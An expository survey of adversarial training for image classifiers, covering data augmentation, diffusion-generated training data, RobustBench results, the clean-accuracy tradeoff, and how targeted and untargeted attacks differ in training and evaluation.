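Yet Rice and colleagues found that Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and MixUp added little to early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that scores best on held-out images. With a smaller network, early stopping alone gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Training to the end gave 51.2% with Cutout and 50.9% with MixUp, and the best versions from those two runs reached 53.3% and 53.7%. Adding half a million photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier helped more, and the best version reached 59.8%.

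A year later, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) obtained a clear gain from augmentation in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. They combined it with weight averaging, which keeps a second copy of the weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← 0.999 · θ′ + 0.001 · θ

The program tests the averaged weights instead of the latest ones. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that averaging acts like combining the votes of several versions of the network, so it helps most when those versions are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Robust overfitting reduces this benefit because the later versions get worse. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with a patch from another, prevents the decline. With averaging, it raised robust accuracy by 3.06 points over random cropping, while MixUp added only 0.91. Their best model reached 60.07% without outside data, 2.93 points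 above the previous best.

The earlier null results thus depended partly on the rest of the training method. According to *AROID* (2023), Li and Spratling then used their IDBH scheme to show that augmentation alone can significantly improve adversarial training if the changes are diverse and suitably hard.

These gains appear to shrink when training data is plentiful. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added a million generated images and compared several augmentation schemes, including Cutout, CutMix and IDBH. With these images, none had higher robust accuracy than common augmentation, although IDBH had been the best without them.

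### Generated images and the CIFAR-10 record

The generated images come from diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise step by step. Early gains in robust accuracy were modest, such as the 2.48 and 4.07 points reported in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Later work used better generators and many more images. The table below combines results that Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) compare in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* with the largest run by Bartoldson and colleagues. The two numbers in each network's name are its depth and width.

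| Generated images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Network size and training length also vary between the rows, so the images do not account for all of the gain. The images probably account for most of the gain in the first step, where robust accuracy rose by eight points even though the network became shallower. Training was also twice as long in that step, but doubling it again with the same million images added only 0.6 points.

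The diffusion models in Huang and colleagues' comparison learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images, so the classifier improves without any new photographs. The reason for this improvement is not settled. Most researchers credit image quality, but Huang and colleagues suggest that this may not be the main factor and point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also train the classifier's internal representation of an attacked image to match the diffusion model's representation of the original. With 50 million generated images and a different type of network, a vision transformer, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.03%.

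As of April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues held the record at 8/255, with 73.71% accuracy under attack, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to their finished network, scores 75.28% on the standard test, but an attack adapted to that operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. On the same leaderboard, a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' original method scores 44.04%, and an ordinarily trained network scores 0.0%.

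Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that more scale can close the rest of the gap. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted the resulting losses with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimate from the runs. Making N and D larger shrinks the first two terms but leaves E. Even with generated images of perfect quality, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 current chips at the time.

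A ceiling near 90% is consistent with the labelling study. If people could correctly label every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Part of the gap between the network's accuracy and 100% therefore comes from test images that no longer fit their labels.

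### Why clean accuracy usually falls

Classical augmentation generally improves accuracy on unaltered images, whereas adversarial training usually reduces it. When Engstrom and colleagues removed random crops from ordinary training, clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.0% to 70.8% on ImageNet.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points for ImageNet at 4/255. For CIFAR-100, the gap was 17.5 points, or 14.0 when only identical architectures were compared. Across all the benchmarks, only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The comparison may understate the loss of accuracy, because many of the robust models were trained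 on generated or other extra images.

A toy example adapted from Tsipras and colleagues (2018) shows one reason for the loss. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the correct label 95% of the time. It also has 1,000 weak features, each made of random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by 0.1 towards the correct label. A model that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time, because averaging cancels most of the noise but keeps the shifts. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can reverse all the shifts, which makes the model wrong 99.9% of the time, but cannot flip the strong feature. Adversarial training therefore pushes the model to rely on the strong feature, which gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

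More data would not recover the five points lost in this example. But results on real images suggest that a shortage of data explains part of the loss there, because clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 91.1% when a million generated images were added to adversarial training. The record network's 93.68% is close to the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for an ordinarily trained network, though that network is smaller and was trained without generated images.

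Adversarial examples can also raise clean accuracy if the network processes them separately. The best-known method is AdvProp, from Xie and colleagues' *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020). Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using the mean and variance of the current batch. Xie and colleagues argued that one set of these layers fits a mixture of clean and adversarial images badly because the two have different statistics. AdvProp gives the adversarial images their own set and shares the other weights. This raised the clean ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points. After training, AdvProp uses only the batch-normalisation layers for clean images, because it aims to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs rather than resistance to attack. Levi and Kontorovich's separate labels for altered images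 also let a network treat the two kinds of image differently.

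## Why does an untargeted attack cover every wrong class?

Most of the adversarial training described so far uses untargeted attacks, and the basic reason is that a robust model has to resist every wrong class. Suppose an engineer wants a model to keep labelling a photograph "pig" whatever an attacker does within the perturbation budget. The model fails if the attacker can make it answer "cow", "airliner" or any other wrong class.

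A wrong class is reachable for an image if some allowed change makes the model predict it. A targeted attack can succeed only if its target is reachable, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed if any wrong class is. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed on exactly the images where a targeted attack could succeed for at least one wrong class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a more efficient, though often less accurate, way of running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

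The same argument can be written with logits. A wrong class t beats the true class y when z(t) − z(y) is positive, and since the order of two maximisations doesn't matter,

max over δ of [max over t of (z(t) − z(y))] = max over t of [max over δ of (z(t) − z(y))]

The left side is a single untargeted search for the largest lead that any wrong class can gain. The right side runs a separate targeted search for each wrong class and keeps the largest lead found. If that lead is negative, no allowed change fools the model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack, point out that the lead, called the margin loss, has a positive maximum whenever an adversarial example exists.

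Adversarial training usually maximises the cross-entropy loss instead, which matches errors less exactly. If the loss of the true label stays below log 2, or about 0.69, for every allowed change, the true class always has a probability above 50%, so the model is always right. Above 0.69, the model can be right or wrong. For example, if a model gives one image of a pig 40% for "pig" and about 6.7% for each of nine other classes, it is right with a loss of 0.92. If it gives another image of a pig 45% for "pig" and 55% for "cow", it is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. A search for the highest loss would pick the first image, although only the second is misclassified.

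Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the usual set-up, in which training minimises the same quantity that the attack maximises. They link this set-up to insufficient robustness and robust overfitting, and argue for a game in which the objectives of training and the attack are not exact opposites.

### What a targeted success rate reveals

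The union argument also limits how far targeted and untargeted success rates can differ. Let K be the number of classes and r the number of reachable wrong classes for an image. Suppose that the attacks are ideal, meaning that they succeed whenever success is possible. An attack on a random wrong class then succeeds with probability r/(K − 1). An untargeted attack succeeds with certainty if r is at least 1 and never if r is 0. Separate attacks on all the wrong classes succeed r times in total. Because r is a whole number from 0 to K − 1, the untargeted result always lies between the other two, and averaging over the images gives

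average success over random targets ≤ untargeted success ≤ sum of the success rates over all targets

In a set of 100 images with ten classes, for example, an attacker might be able to reach no wrong class for 60 images, one for 30 and all nine for 10. Attacks with random targets would then succeed 13.3% of the time, and untargeted attacks 40% of the time. Adding the success rates for all nine targets gives 120%, because the sum counts an image once for each wrong class the attacker can reach.

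The gap can be much larger with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. If every image has exactly one reachable wrong class, an ideal untargeted attack succeeds on every image, while a random-target attack picks that class 1 time in 999, for a success rate of about 0.1%.

A low random-target success rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. With ten classes, a rate of 5% is compatible with an untargeted success rate anywhere from 5% to 45%. With 1,000 classes, a rate of 0.1% is compatible with almost any untargeted rate. Robust accuracy under a random-target attack may give a better warning because it also counts misclassifications into classes other than the target, but the attack does not aim for them.

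With only two classes, all three quantities are equal and the two attacks are the same. The argument assumes that every error matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives malware detection as an exception, since a defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign.

### Why the harder goal makes a weaker defence

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, state two rules that seem to conflict. An attack that can produce targeted examples is stronger than one limited to untargeted examples, but a defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks.

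An untargeted attack succeeds when the model predicts any wrong class, so its possible successes are the union of those for every target class. An attacker who gets a pig classified as an airliner has therefore also achieved the easier, untargeted goal. A defense that prevents every misclassification of the pig also prevents "airliner", but one that prevents only "airliner" may still allow "cow".

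The word "stronger" has caused some confusion in comparisons of targeted and untargeted attacks. Lindqvist (2021) notes in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* that Carlini and Wagner call targeted attacks more powerful, while Kurakin and colleagues found them much weaker in a 2018 report. Lindqvist tested both kinds on a small CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy was 84.3% on clean images, 44.9% under PGD towards random targets and 10.9% under untargeted PGD. The two views are compatible because a targeted attack has a harder goal, so it succeeds less often but demonstrates more when it does.

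The size of the gap in that experiment is less reliable than its direction, because Lindqvist's targeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack may not have been working properly. It lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, whereas Carlini and Wagner report 100% success with their own attacks.

Carlini and Wagner choose either a random target, the easiest class to reach, or the hardest. Attacking the easiest class amounts to an untargeted attack. On ImageNet they saved time by trying only 100 random targets per image. This is reasonable when many classes are reachable, but if only one is, the sample has about a 10% chance of including it.

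### What training on a target minimises

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye also object to targeted attacks in training, because these attacks change the problem that training solves. The min-max objective requires maximizing the loss on the true label, but a targeted attack minimizes the loss on a chosen wrong label, which can produce a different image.

Suppose that the budget allows two altered versions of the pig photograph, with these results:

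| | Logits for pig, cow, airliner | Loss of "pig" | Loss of "airliner" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2.0, 3.5, 1.0 | 1.77 | 2.77 | cow |
| Version B | 3.0, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.60 | 1.10 | pig |

An untargeted attack picks version A because "pig" has the higher loss there. A targeted attack towards "airliner" picks version B because "airliner" has the lower loss there. Training on version B makes a correct prediction more confident but does not directly address the error in version A.

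In general, if δₜ is the change that a targeted attack finds, then

L(θ, x + δₜ, y) ≤ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Training on targeted examples reduces the left side, which is only a lower bound on the worst loss, so the worst loss can stay large. Untargeted PGD also finds only a lower bound in practice, but a better search brings that bound closer to the worst loss, whereas even a perfect search for "airliner" would still return version B.

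Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye raised this objection against Adversarial Logit Pairing, an ImageNet defence trained on targeted examples, and their attacks broke the defence. Its designers had cited advice to evaluate ImageNet attacks in the targeted setting. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this advice is about evaluating attacks and does not apply to training a model or showing that a defence is secure.

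Untargeted training has a related weakness: training the model against one of two equally harmful changes to an input may make the other more harmful. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen at any learning rate and proposes Danskin's Descent Direction as a remedy.

It is uncertain how much this result matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary PGD training still performs better than their correction on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and that current theory cannot explain why.

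### How one gradient combines the wrong classes

An untargeted attack never chooses a class explicitly, but its gradient contains a term for every wrong class. In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

L(x, y) = −z(y) + log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Differentiating the logarithm gives the gradient of each logit, weighted by that class's probability. Croce and Hein write the result as

∇L(x, y) = −(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + Σ p(t) ∇z(t)

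where the sum runs over the wrong classes t and all gradients are with respect to the pixels. Since the probabilities add up to 1, 1 − p(y) equals the sum of the p(t). Substituting this and collecting the terms for each class gives

∇L(x, y) = Σ p(t) ∇[z(t) − z(y)]

The untargeted gradient is a weighted sum of terms, one for each wrong class t. Each term points in the direction that most quickly raises the score of t relative to that of the true class, and classes to which the model already assigns a higher probability get more weight.

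For the toy pig photograph, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, "cow" has a probability of 11.4% and "airliner" 4.2%. "Cow" therefore gets 73% of the weight and "airliner" 27%. The ratio between the two weights is exp(z(cow) − z(airliner)), so it grows exponentially with the difference between their logits. If a few attack steps change the logits to 3, 2.8 and 1, the share of "cow" rises to 86%. An attack that starts as a mixture can therefore become nearly a targeted attack on the most likely wrong class.

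The weights also change during training. If the network learns to tell pigs from cows and the logit of "cow" falls to 0 while that of "airliner" stays at 1, "airliner" now gets 73% of the weight. The next attack therefore pushes mostly toward "airliner", the new weak point, without the engineer having to choose it. A random target does not depend on the model, and the least-likely rule, which does, picks the class with the smallest weight in the untargeted gradient.

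The same derivation for a targeted attack gives

−∇L(x, t) = Σ p(j) ∇[z(t) − z(j)], summed over every class j except t

The targeted attack is optimized to raise the score for "airliner" above the scores for both "pig" and "cow". Raising it above "cow" is unnecessary if the goal is only to make the model wrong.

One weakness of the untargeted gradient is that its weights add up to 1 − p(y), which is almost zero when the model is very confident. Taking the sign fixes this when the gradient is merely small, but a computer may round small values to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero in another team's CIFAR-10 defence, and PGD was ineffective. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, PGD worked much better.

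### Why the errors gather on similar classes

Because the most likely wrong classes dominate the gradient, untargeted attacks should produce some errors far more often than others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (Hou, Han and Li, 2023) tested a CIFAR-10 network with 20 steps of untargeted PGD. The network labelled more than 40% of the dog images "cat" and more than 40% of the cat images "dog". If the errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would have received at most about 11% of the images.

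They attribute the pattern to the network's internal representations. When they mapped 1,000 images using the layer before the output, cats and dogs appeared close together. The output layer computes each class's logit by comparing an image's representation with a stored vector for that class. In their ResNet-18 network, these vectors had nearly equal lengths, from 1.08 to 1.13, so the logits depended mainly on how closely the representation's direction matched each vector's. A dog image's representation points partly in the direction of the "cat" vector, which gives "cat" a large weight in the attack.

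Their formal proof needs a correction. It assumes that the true class has a probability of exactly 1 and drops that class's term from the gradient. But every wrong class then has a probability of 0, so the remaining terms vanish too. The formula with p(t) as weights supports the same conclusion without this assumption.

Clustering does not contradict the union argument. If an attack makes the model classify a dog as a cat, the image counts as a failure, whether or not the attacker could also have reached "airplane". If a thorough search shows that the wrong class whose score can rise highest relative to "dog" still cannot overtake it, then no wrong class can. But that class may not be the most likely wrong class on the clean image, so an attack that moves towards "cat" may miss a route to "airplane".

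Hou and colleagues used the pattern to design a training method that gives similar classes more weight in the loss. The share of dog images labelled "cat" fell to 30.6%. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose to 58.3%, compared with 46.7% for Mądry and colleagues' method and 51.8% for TRADES. Most of this advantage disappeared under AutoAttack, a more varied set of attacks, where Hou and colleagues' method scored 48.1%, Mądry and colleagues' 46.9% and TRADES 47.3%. Part of the drop in dog-to-cat errors may therefore have occurred only because PGD had become worse at finding them.

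### Where the search falls short of the goal

The union argument describes an ideal attack, but a gradient search follows one path at a time and can end at the wrong class. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show this with a linear model that has one input and three classes. To put numbers on their example, let the attacker shift the input by any amount a between −1 and 1, and let the leads of the two wrong classes over "pig" be

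- cow: a − 1.1
- airliner: −1.3a − 1.1

The attack can't make the model predict "cow", because that class's lead over the correct class is still −0.1 at a = 1. It can make the model predict "airliner", which has a lead of 0.2 at a = −1. An untargeted search on the margin loss raises whichever wrong class currently scores higher. If the search starts at a positive a, that class is "cow", so it moves to a = 1 and fails. If it starts at a negative a, it moves to a = −1 and succeeds. One random start therefore finds the error half the time, and at least one of two starts finds it 75% of the time. Two targeted searches, one for each wrong class, always find it.

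Gowal and colleagues repeated the test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes, allowing two starts for each. When an error was possible, the untargeted search found it 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded if both wrong classes were reachable, but succeeded 92.39% of the time if only one was. With more classes, the search also became less reliable as fewer wrong classes were reachable. The union argument gives untargeted attacks their largest advantage over random targets when few wrong classes are reachable, which Gowal and colleagues expect to be typical of good classifiers.

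Gowal and colleagues also prove that if the model is linear within the budget, running one targeted search per wrong class always finds the best attack. This guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks, and they construct cases in which the ordinary untargeted search does better. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the two approaches had similar results: the model kept 93.2% accuracy against a single 40-step untargeted run and 92.7% against a targeted one.

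Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence with both kinds of attack. Many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the right answer, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a wrong one, which is not exactly the same goal. The choice of loss matters for similar reasons. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) finds that the margin loss is the most reliable on average but sometimes does worse than cross-entropy. Combining cross-entropy with another loss in one run always gave a stronger attack than either loss alone.

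A missed class matters less in training than in a single test, because the attack restarts from a new random point in every epoch. If the toy model stayed fixed, the chance of missing "airliner" ten times in a row would be about 1 in 1,000. Gowal and colleagues also give a harder example, in which two random starts find the error only 25% of the time. Ten epochs with one start each would still miss it 24% of the time.

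The union argument is about which errors an attack can find, not what a network learns from them. Training against one wrong class may also make others harder to reach, for instance if the network learns to rely on features that small changes cannot alter. Gowal and colleagues tested three ImageNet networks trained only on random targets at a budget of 16/255, and all three had some robustness to untargeted attacks.

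## What does training on one target leave exposed?

Suppose an engineer trains a classifier only against attacks towards "airliner". By the union argument, the model is still unsafe if an attacker can reach any other wrong class. The training might protect against attacks towards "airliner" alone, or it might also make the other classes harder to reach. Both outcomes are possible even in a three-class linear classifier, which is small enough to check by hand.

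### Two repairs to a linear classifier

Suppose an input has three features, x = (1, 0.2, 0.2), and an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 0.4. Each class's logit is a weighted sum of the features, with separate weights for each class.

| Class | Weights | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| True class | (1, 2, 2) | 1.8 |
| A | (0, −3, 2) | −0.2 |
| B | (0, 2, −3) | −0.2 |

The true class has a margin of 2.0 over each wrong class. Its weights minus A's are (1, 5, 0), whose absolute values add up to 6, so an attacker can remove up to 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from the margin over A. That lowers the margin to −0.4, so the attack succeeds. The same holds for B, where the difference is (1, 0, 5).

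Now suppose that training against A changes A's weights to (0, 2, 2). The margin over A drops to 1.0, but the difference in weights is now (1, 0, 0), so the attacker can remove only 0.4 and can no longer make the model predict A. The margin over B is still 2.0, and the attacker can still remove 2.4. Changing the input to (0.6, 0.2, −0.2) gives the true class a logit of 0.6, A a logit of 0 and B a logit of 1.0, so the model predicts B.

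Training against one target can also protect against another. If the true class instead starts with weights of (1, 5, 0), and A and B both start with (0, 0, 0), the margins are again 2.0 and the attacker can again remove 2.4. If training against A then changes the true class's weights to (1, 0, 0), the margin over A becomes 1.0 and the attacker can remove only 0.4. The same is true for B, although no training attack targeted it, because the true class's logit is part of both margins.

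| Weights that change | Lowest margin over A | Lowest margin over B |
|---|---|---|
| A's own | −0.4 → 0.6 | −0.4 → −0.4 |
| The true class's | −0.4 → 0.6 | −0.4 → 0.6 |

An engineer who measured only attacks towards A would see the same improvement in both cases.

The end weights in these examples were chosen by hand, not learned in training. The examples show that a repair in the target's own weights protects only against that target, while a repair in weights that several margins share can also protect against other targets.

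A real training step does some of each. In the first classifier, a targeted FGSM step towards A produces the input (0.6, −0.2, 0.6), to which the model assigns probabilities of 40% for the true class, 59% for A and 1% for B. The cross-entropy update moves each class's weights in proportion to the error in its probability, which is 60 percentage points for the true class, 59 for A and 1 for B. With a learning rate of 1.5, one update raises the lowest margin over A from −0.40 to 0.10, so attacks towards A no longer succeed. The lowest margin over B rises only to −0.29, so an attack towards B still can.

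The small gain against B comes almost entirely from changes to the true class's weights. B's own weights hardly change, because an attack that makes the model predict A leaves B with very little probability. Further training might also protect against attacks that target B, but the choice of attack doesn't ensure this.

### How far protection spreads in deep networks

Classes share more in a deep network than in this linear model, because they all use the same layers up to the last one. If training makes those layers less sensitive to small changes in the input, it may become harder for an attack to push an input into any of the wrong classes.

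Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, give a theoretical reason to expect some protection to spread to other targets. As in the toy example adapted from Tsipras and colleagues, their images contain a few strong features, such as a cat's ears, and many weak ones, such as fine texture. They prove that, in a two-layer network, ordinary training mainly learns the weak features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the strong ones. A network that recognises a pig by its strong features keeps a high logit for "pig" whichever wrong class the attacker chooses. But their proof uses an attack that only lowers the true class's score, so it does not cover training on one target.

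In *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) measured how robustness spreads between classes of images. They trained ten CIFAR-10 networks, each with untargeted PGD attacks on the images of one class and clean images of the other nine, then tested all ten classes with AutoAttack. The training attacks had a budget of 0.5 in the 2-norm. The last column below averages their per-class results for a network trained with attacks on every class.

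| Class attacked in training | Robust accuracy on that class | Average on the other nine | The same nine when training attacks every class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 94% | 17.1% | 67% |
| Cat | 50% | 37.8% | 72% |

Attacking only cats during training gave the other classes about half the robustness of full adversarial training, and attacking only cars gave them about a quarter. Without adversarial training, robust accuracy was close to 0% for every class, so a good deal of protection reached classes that training had never attacked.

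Robustness can spread more between classes that look different than between classes that look alike. Trucks resemble cars, but robust accuracy on trucks was 35% after training on attacked cars, 53% after training on attacked cats and 56% after training on attacked birds. Losch and colleagues found that attacking hard-to-classify classes during training generally makes a model more robust on other classes than attacking easy ones does. In another experiment, attacking only half of the training data recovered most of the robustness of full adversarial training, even on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

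These results are evidence against the idea that a network learns robustness separately for each class. They do not establish what happens when training uses only one target, because leaving out source classes is different from leaving out target classes. CIFAR-10 has 90 possible errors, counting each pair of a true class and a wrong class. Attacking only cat images covers the nine errors in which a cat is classified as something else, while attacking every image towards "cat" covers the nine in which something else is classified as a cat. Each approach leaves a different set of 81 errors without a direct attack.

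Losch and colleagues' untargeted attacks on cats could push an image towards any of the nine wrong classes, so training could include perturbations that made images look more like dogs, deer or trucks. Attacks with "cat" as their only target are never aimed at producing those perturbations. That target also doesn't work for photographs of cats, because "cat" is already their correct class, so the engineer must leave them clean or choose another target for them.

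Han, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Once a MAN*, come closer to the one-target case. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier using generator networks, each trained to produce perturbations towards one fixed class, then fine-tuned the classifier on clean images and altered images from one, five or ten generators. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under a multi-step attack with random targets. Perturbation sizes are root-mean-square changes per pixel value on the 0–255 scale.

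| Targets used in training | Change of 8 | Change of 12 | Change of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| 1 | 81.9% | 73.7% | 63.4% |
| 5 | 86.6% | 81.4% | 73.9% |
| 10 | 88.7% | 84.8% | 79.1% |

Training on one target gave most of the protection, but the advantage of training on ten targets grew from 7 points to 16 as the attack got stronger. This is consistent with training fixing some weaknesses that are shared across targets and others that are specific to the target used.

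The absolute figures are probably much too favourable, however. Han and colleagues computed the test attacks on the original, undefended classifier and then applied them to the fine-tuned ones. An attacker with access to a fine-tuned classifier could attack it directly, and networks trained on perturbations made for another network tend to do badly against direct attacks. The random targets also seem to have included the correct class. For the undefended classifier at a change of 8, the target success rate was 99.4% and the accuracy 9.5%. These add up to more than 100%, so some images must have counted both as correctly classified and as hitting their target.

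Apparently, no one has published an experiment that trains a deep network on one fixed target and then attacks it directly towards the other classes. The claim that such training leaves those classes exposed therefore rests on argument and indirect evidence. The argument shows that exposure is possible, but the indirect experiments suggest that some protection would spread to the other classes. They do not show how much would remain under a direct attack.

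### Four ways to choose the target

Engineers who train on targeted attacks rarely use the same target class for every image. They usually vary the target from image to image, which changes what training is likely to miss.

| Target | What training attacks | What is most likely to stay open |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed class | Errors into that class | Errors into every other class, and errors on images of the target class |
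| The least likely class | Errors that the model finds least plausible | Errors into similar classes |
| A random wrong class | All errors, equally often | The few reachable classes, if there are many classes in total |
| A class weighted by past confusions | Mostly errors that have been common so far | Errors that have been rare so far |

The least-likely rule covers many classes across a dataset, but for any one image it picks the class an attacker would have the least reason to try. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018) compared three networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks from random starting points, at a budget of 8/255. One was trained against attacks targeting the least likely class, one against attacks targeting the most likely wrong class, and one against untargeted attacks.

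| Training attack | Accuracy under least-likely attack | Accuracy under attack on the most likely wrong class | Accuracy under seven-step untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely class | 70.7% | 44.0% | 36.0% |
| Untargeted | 75.5% | 55.4% | 48.0% |
| Most likely wrong class | 80.1% | 63.9% | 48.4% |

The network trained on least likely classes lost 27 points when the attacker switched to the most likely wrong class. The other two networks lost 20 and 16 points from the same switch, so most of that drop is not specific to training on least likely classes. The extra loss of 7 to 11 points better indicates how vulnerable that training leaves the network.

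The least-likely network was also the weakest of the three against the attack it had trained on. An escape to another class does not easily explain this. Wang and Zhang suggest that the training attack was too weak, because a small change can rarely turn an image into something that looks very different. The test used only one-step training, so the size of the effect may differ with stronger attacks.

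Random targets do not exclude any class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so in each epoch training attacks about 556 dog images towards "cat" and as many towards "airplane". ImageNet has about 1,280 images per class and 999 wrong classes, so each pair of true class and target class gets only about 1.3 attacks per epoch. If an attack can push a photograph into only one wrong class, there is a 90% chance that 100 epochs of training never use that class as the photograph's target.

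Training on other photographs, or on other targets, can still protect against that error, depending on how far the protection spreads. On CIFAR-10, where random targets cover every class many times, robust accuracy was only about two points lower in one comparison by Medi, Jung and Keuper.

Adversarially trained networks are much more robust on some classes than on others, which *TRIX* (2025) calls the adversarial fairness problem. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) addresses this by sampling each class as a target in proportion to how often the model has wrongly predicted it, so the targets change as the model's errors change.

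It is unclear whether this weighting helps by itself. In supplementary tests on CIFAR-10, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2025) compared weighted targets with random ones, using the same network and PGD attacks. With one fixed budget for all classes, robust accuracy was 43.5% with weighted targets and 43.6% with random ones. On the least robust class, it was 17.7% with weighted targets and 19.0% with random ones, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

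Weighted targets came out slightly ahead, by 46.6% to 46.2%, when each class also had its own budget. The rule for that budget is

εₖ = (λ + rₖ) · ε

where rₖ is the current robust accuracy on class k and λ is a constant. Classes that are already robust therefore get stronger attacks. Medi and colleagues credit the weighting for the improvement, but 0.4 points is also within the variation between runs.

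Untargeted attacks also favor some wrong classes over others, as the dog-to-cat errors showed. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) conjectures that this tendency is closely tied to uneven robustness and proposes a training method to balance it.

### Protecting some errors on purpose

Leaving a model exposed to some errors can be sensible if those errors do little harm. In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) let the engineer specify which errors matter with a cost matrix C, where C(y, t) is the harm done when an attacker makes the model classify an image of class y as class t. In the simplest version, an entry is 1 if the error matters and 0 if it doesn't.

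Their method doesn't search for adversarial examples. It uses a technique that Wong and Kolter published in 2018 to compute a number J(x, t), which the margin over class t cannot fall below anywhere within the budget. If J is positive, no attack within the budget can make t overtake the true class. Leaving aside how the method averages over images and classes, the training loss is

L(x, y) + α · log[1 + Σ C(y, t) · exp(−J(x, t))]

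where the sum runs over the wrong classes t, and α sets the weight of robustness relative to clean accuracy. An error with zero cost drops out of the sum, so training has no direct reason to prevent it.

For a linear model, J is exactly the lowest margin. In the first linear classifier, if only A has a cost of 1, the robustness term starts at log(1 + e^0.4), or 0.91. Changing A's weights to (0, 2, 2) roughly halves the term to log(1 + e^−0.6), or 0.44, but the classifier is still vulnerable to attacks that target B.

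Zhang and Evans tested small networks on MNIST, with a budget of 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1, and on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255. They compared each with a network trained to resist all errors equally. Certified error is the share of relevant images for which the method cannot rule out a protected error, so it is an upper limit on an attacker's success rate rather than a measurement of it.

| Dataset | Protected errors | Certified error, all errors weighted equally | Certified error, cost-sensitive training |
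|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 classified as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST | Any other digit classified as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| MNIST | Any error on an odd digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frog classified as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any other class classified as deer | 16.99% | 3.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any error on a dog | 57.20% | 28.90% |

The gains were largest when the engineer protected against few errors. Certified error fell by about 90% for fours classified as nines, but by only 31% when the engineer protected against half of all possible errors. Error on clean images fell or stayed about the same. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 31.8% to 27.9% in the frog task and to 26.7% in the deer task. On MNIST, it stayed between about 2.5% and 3.5%, compared with 3.4% for equal protection.

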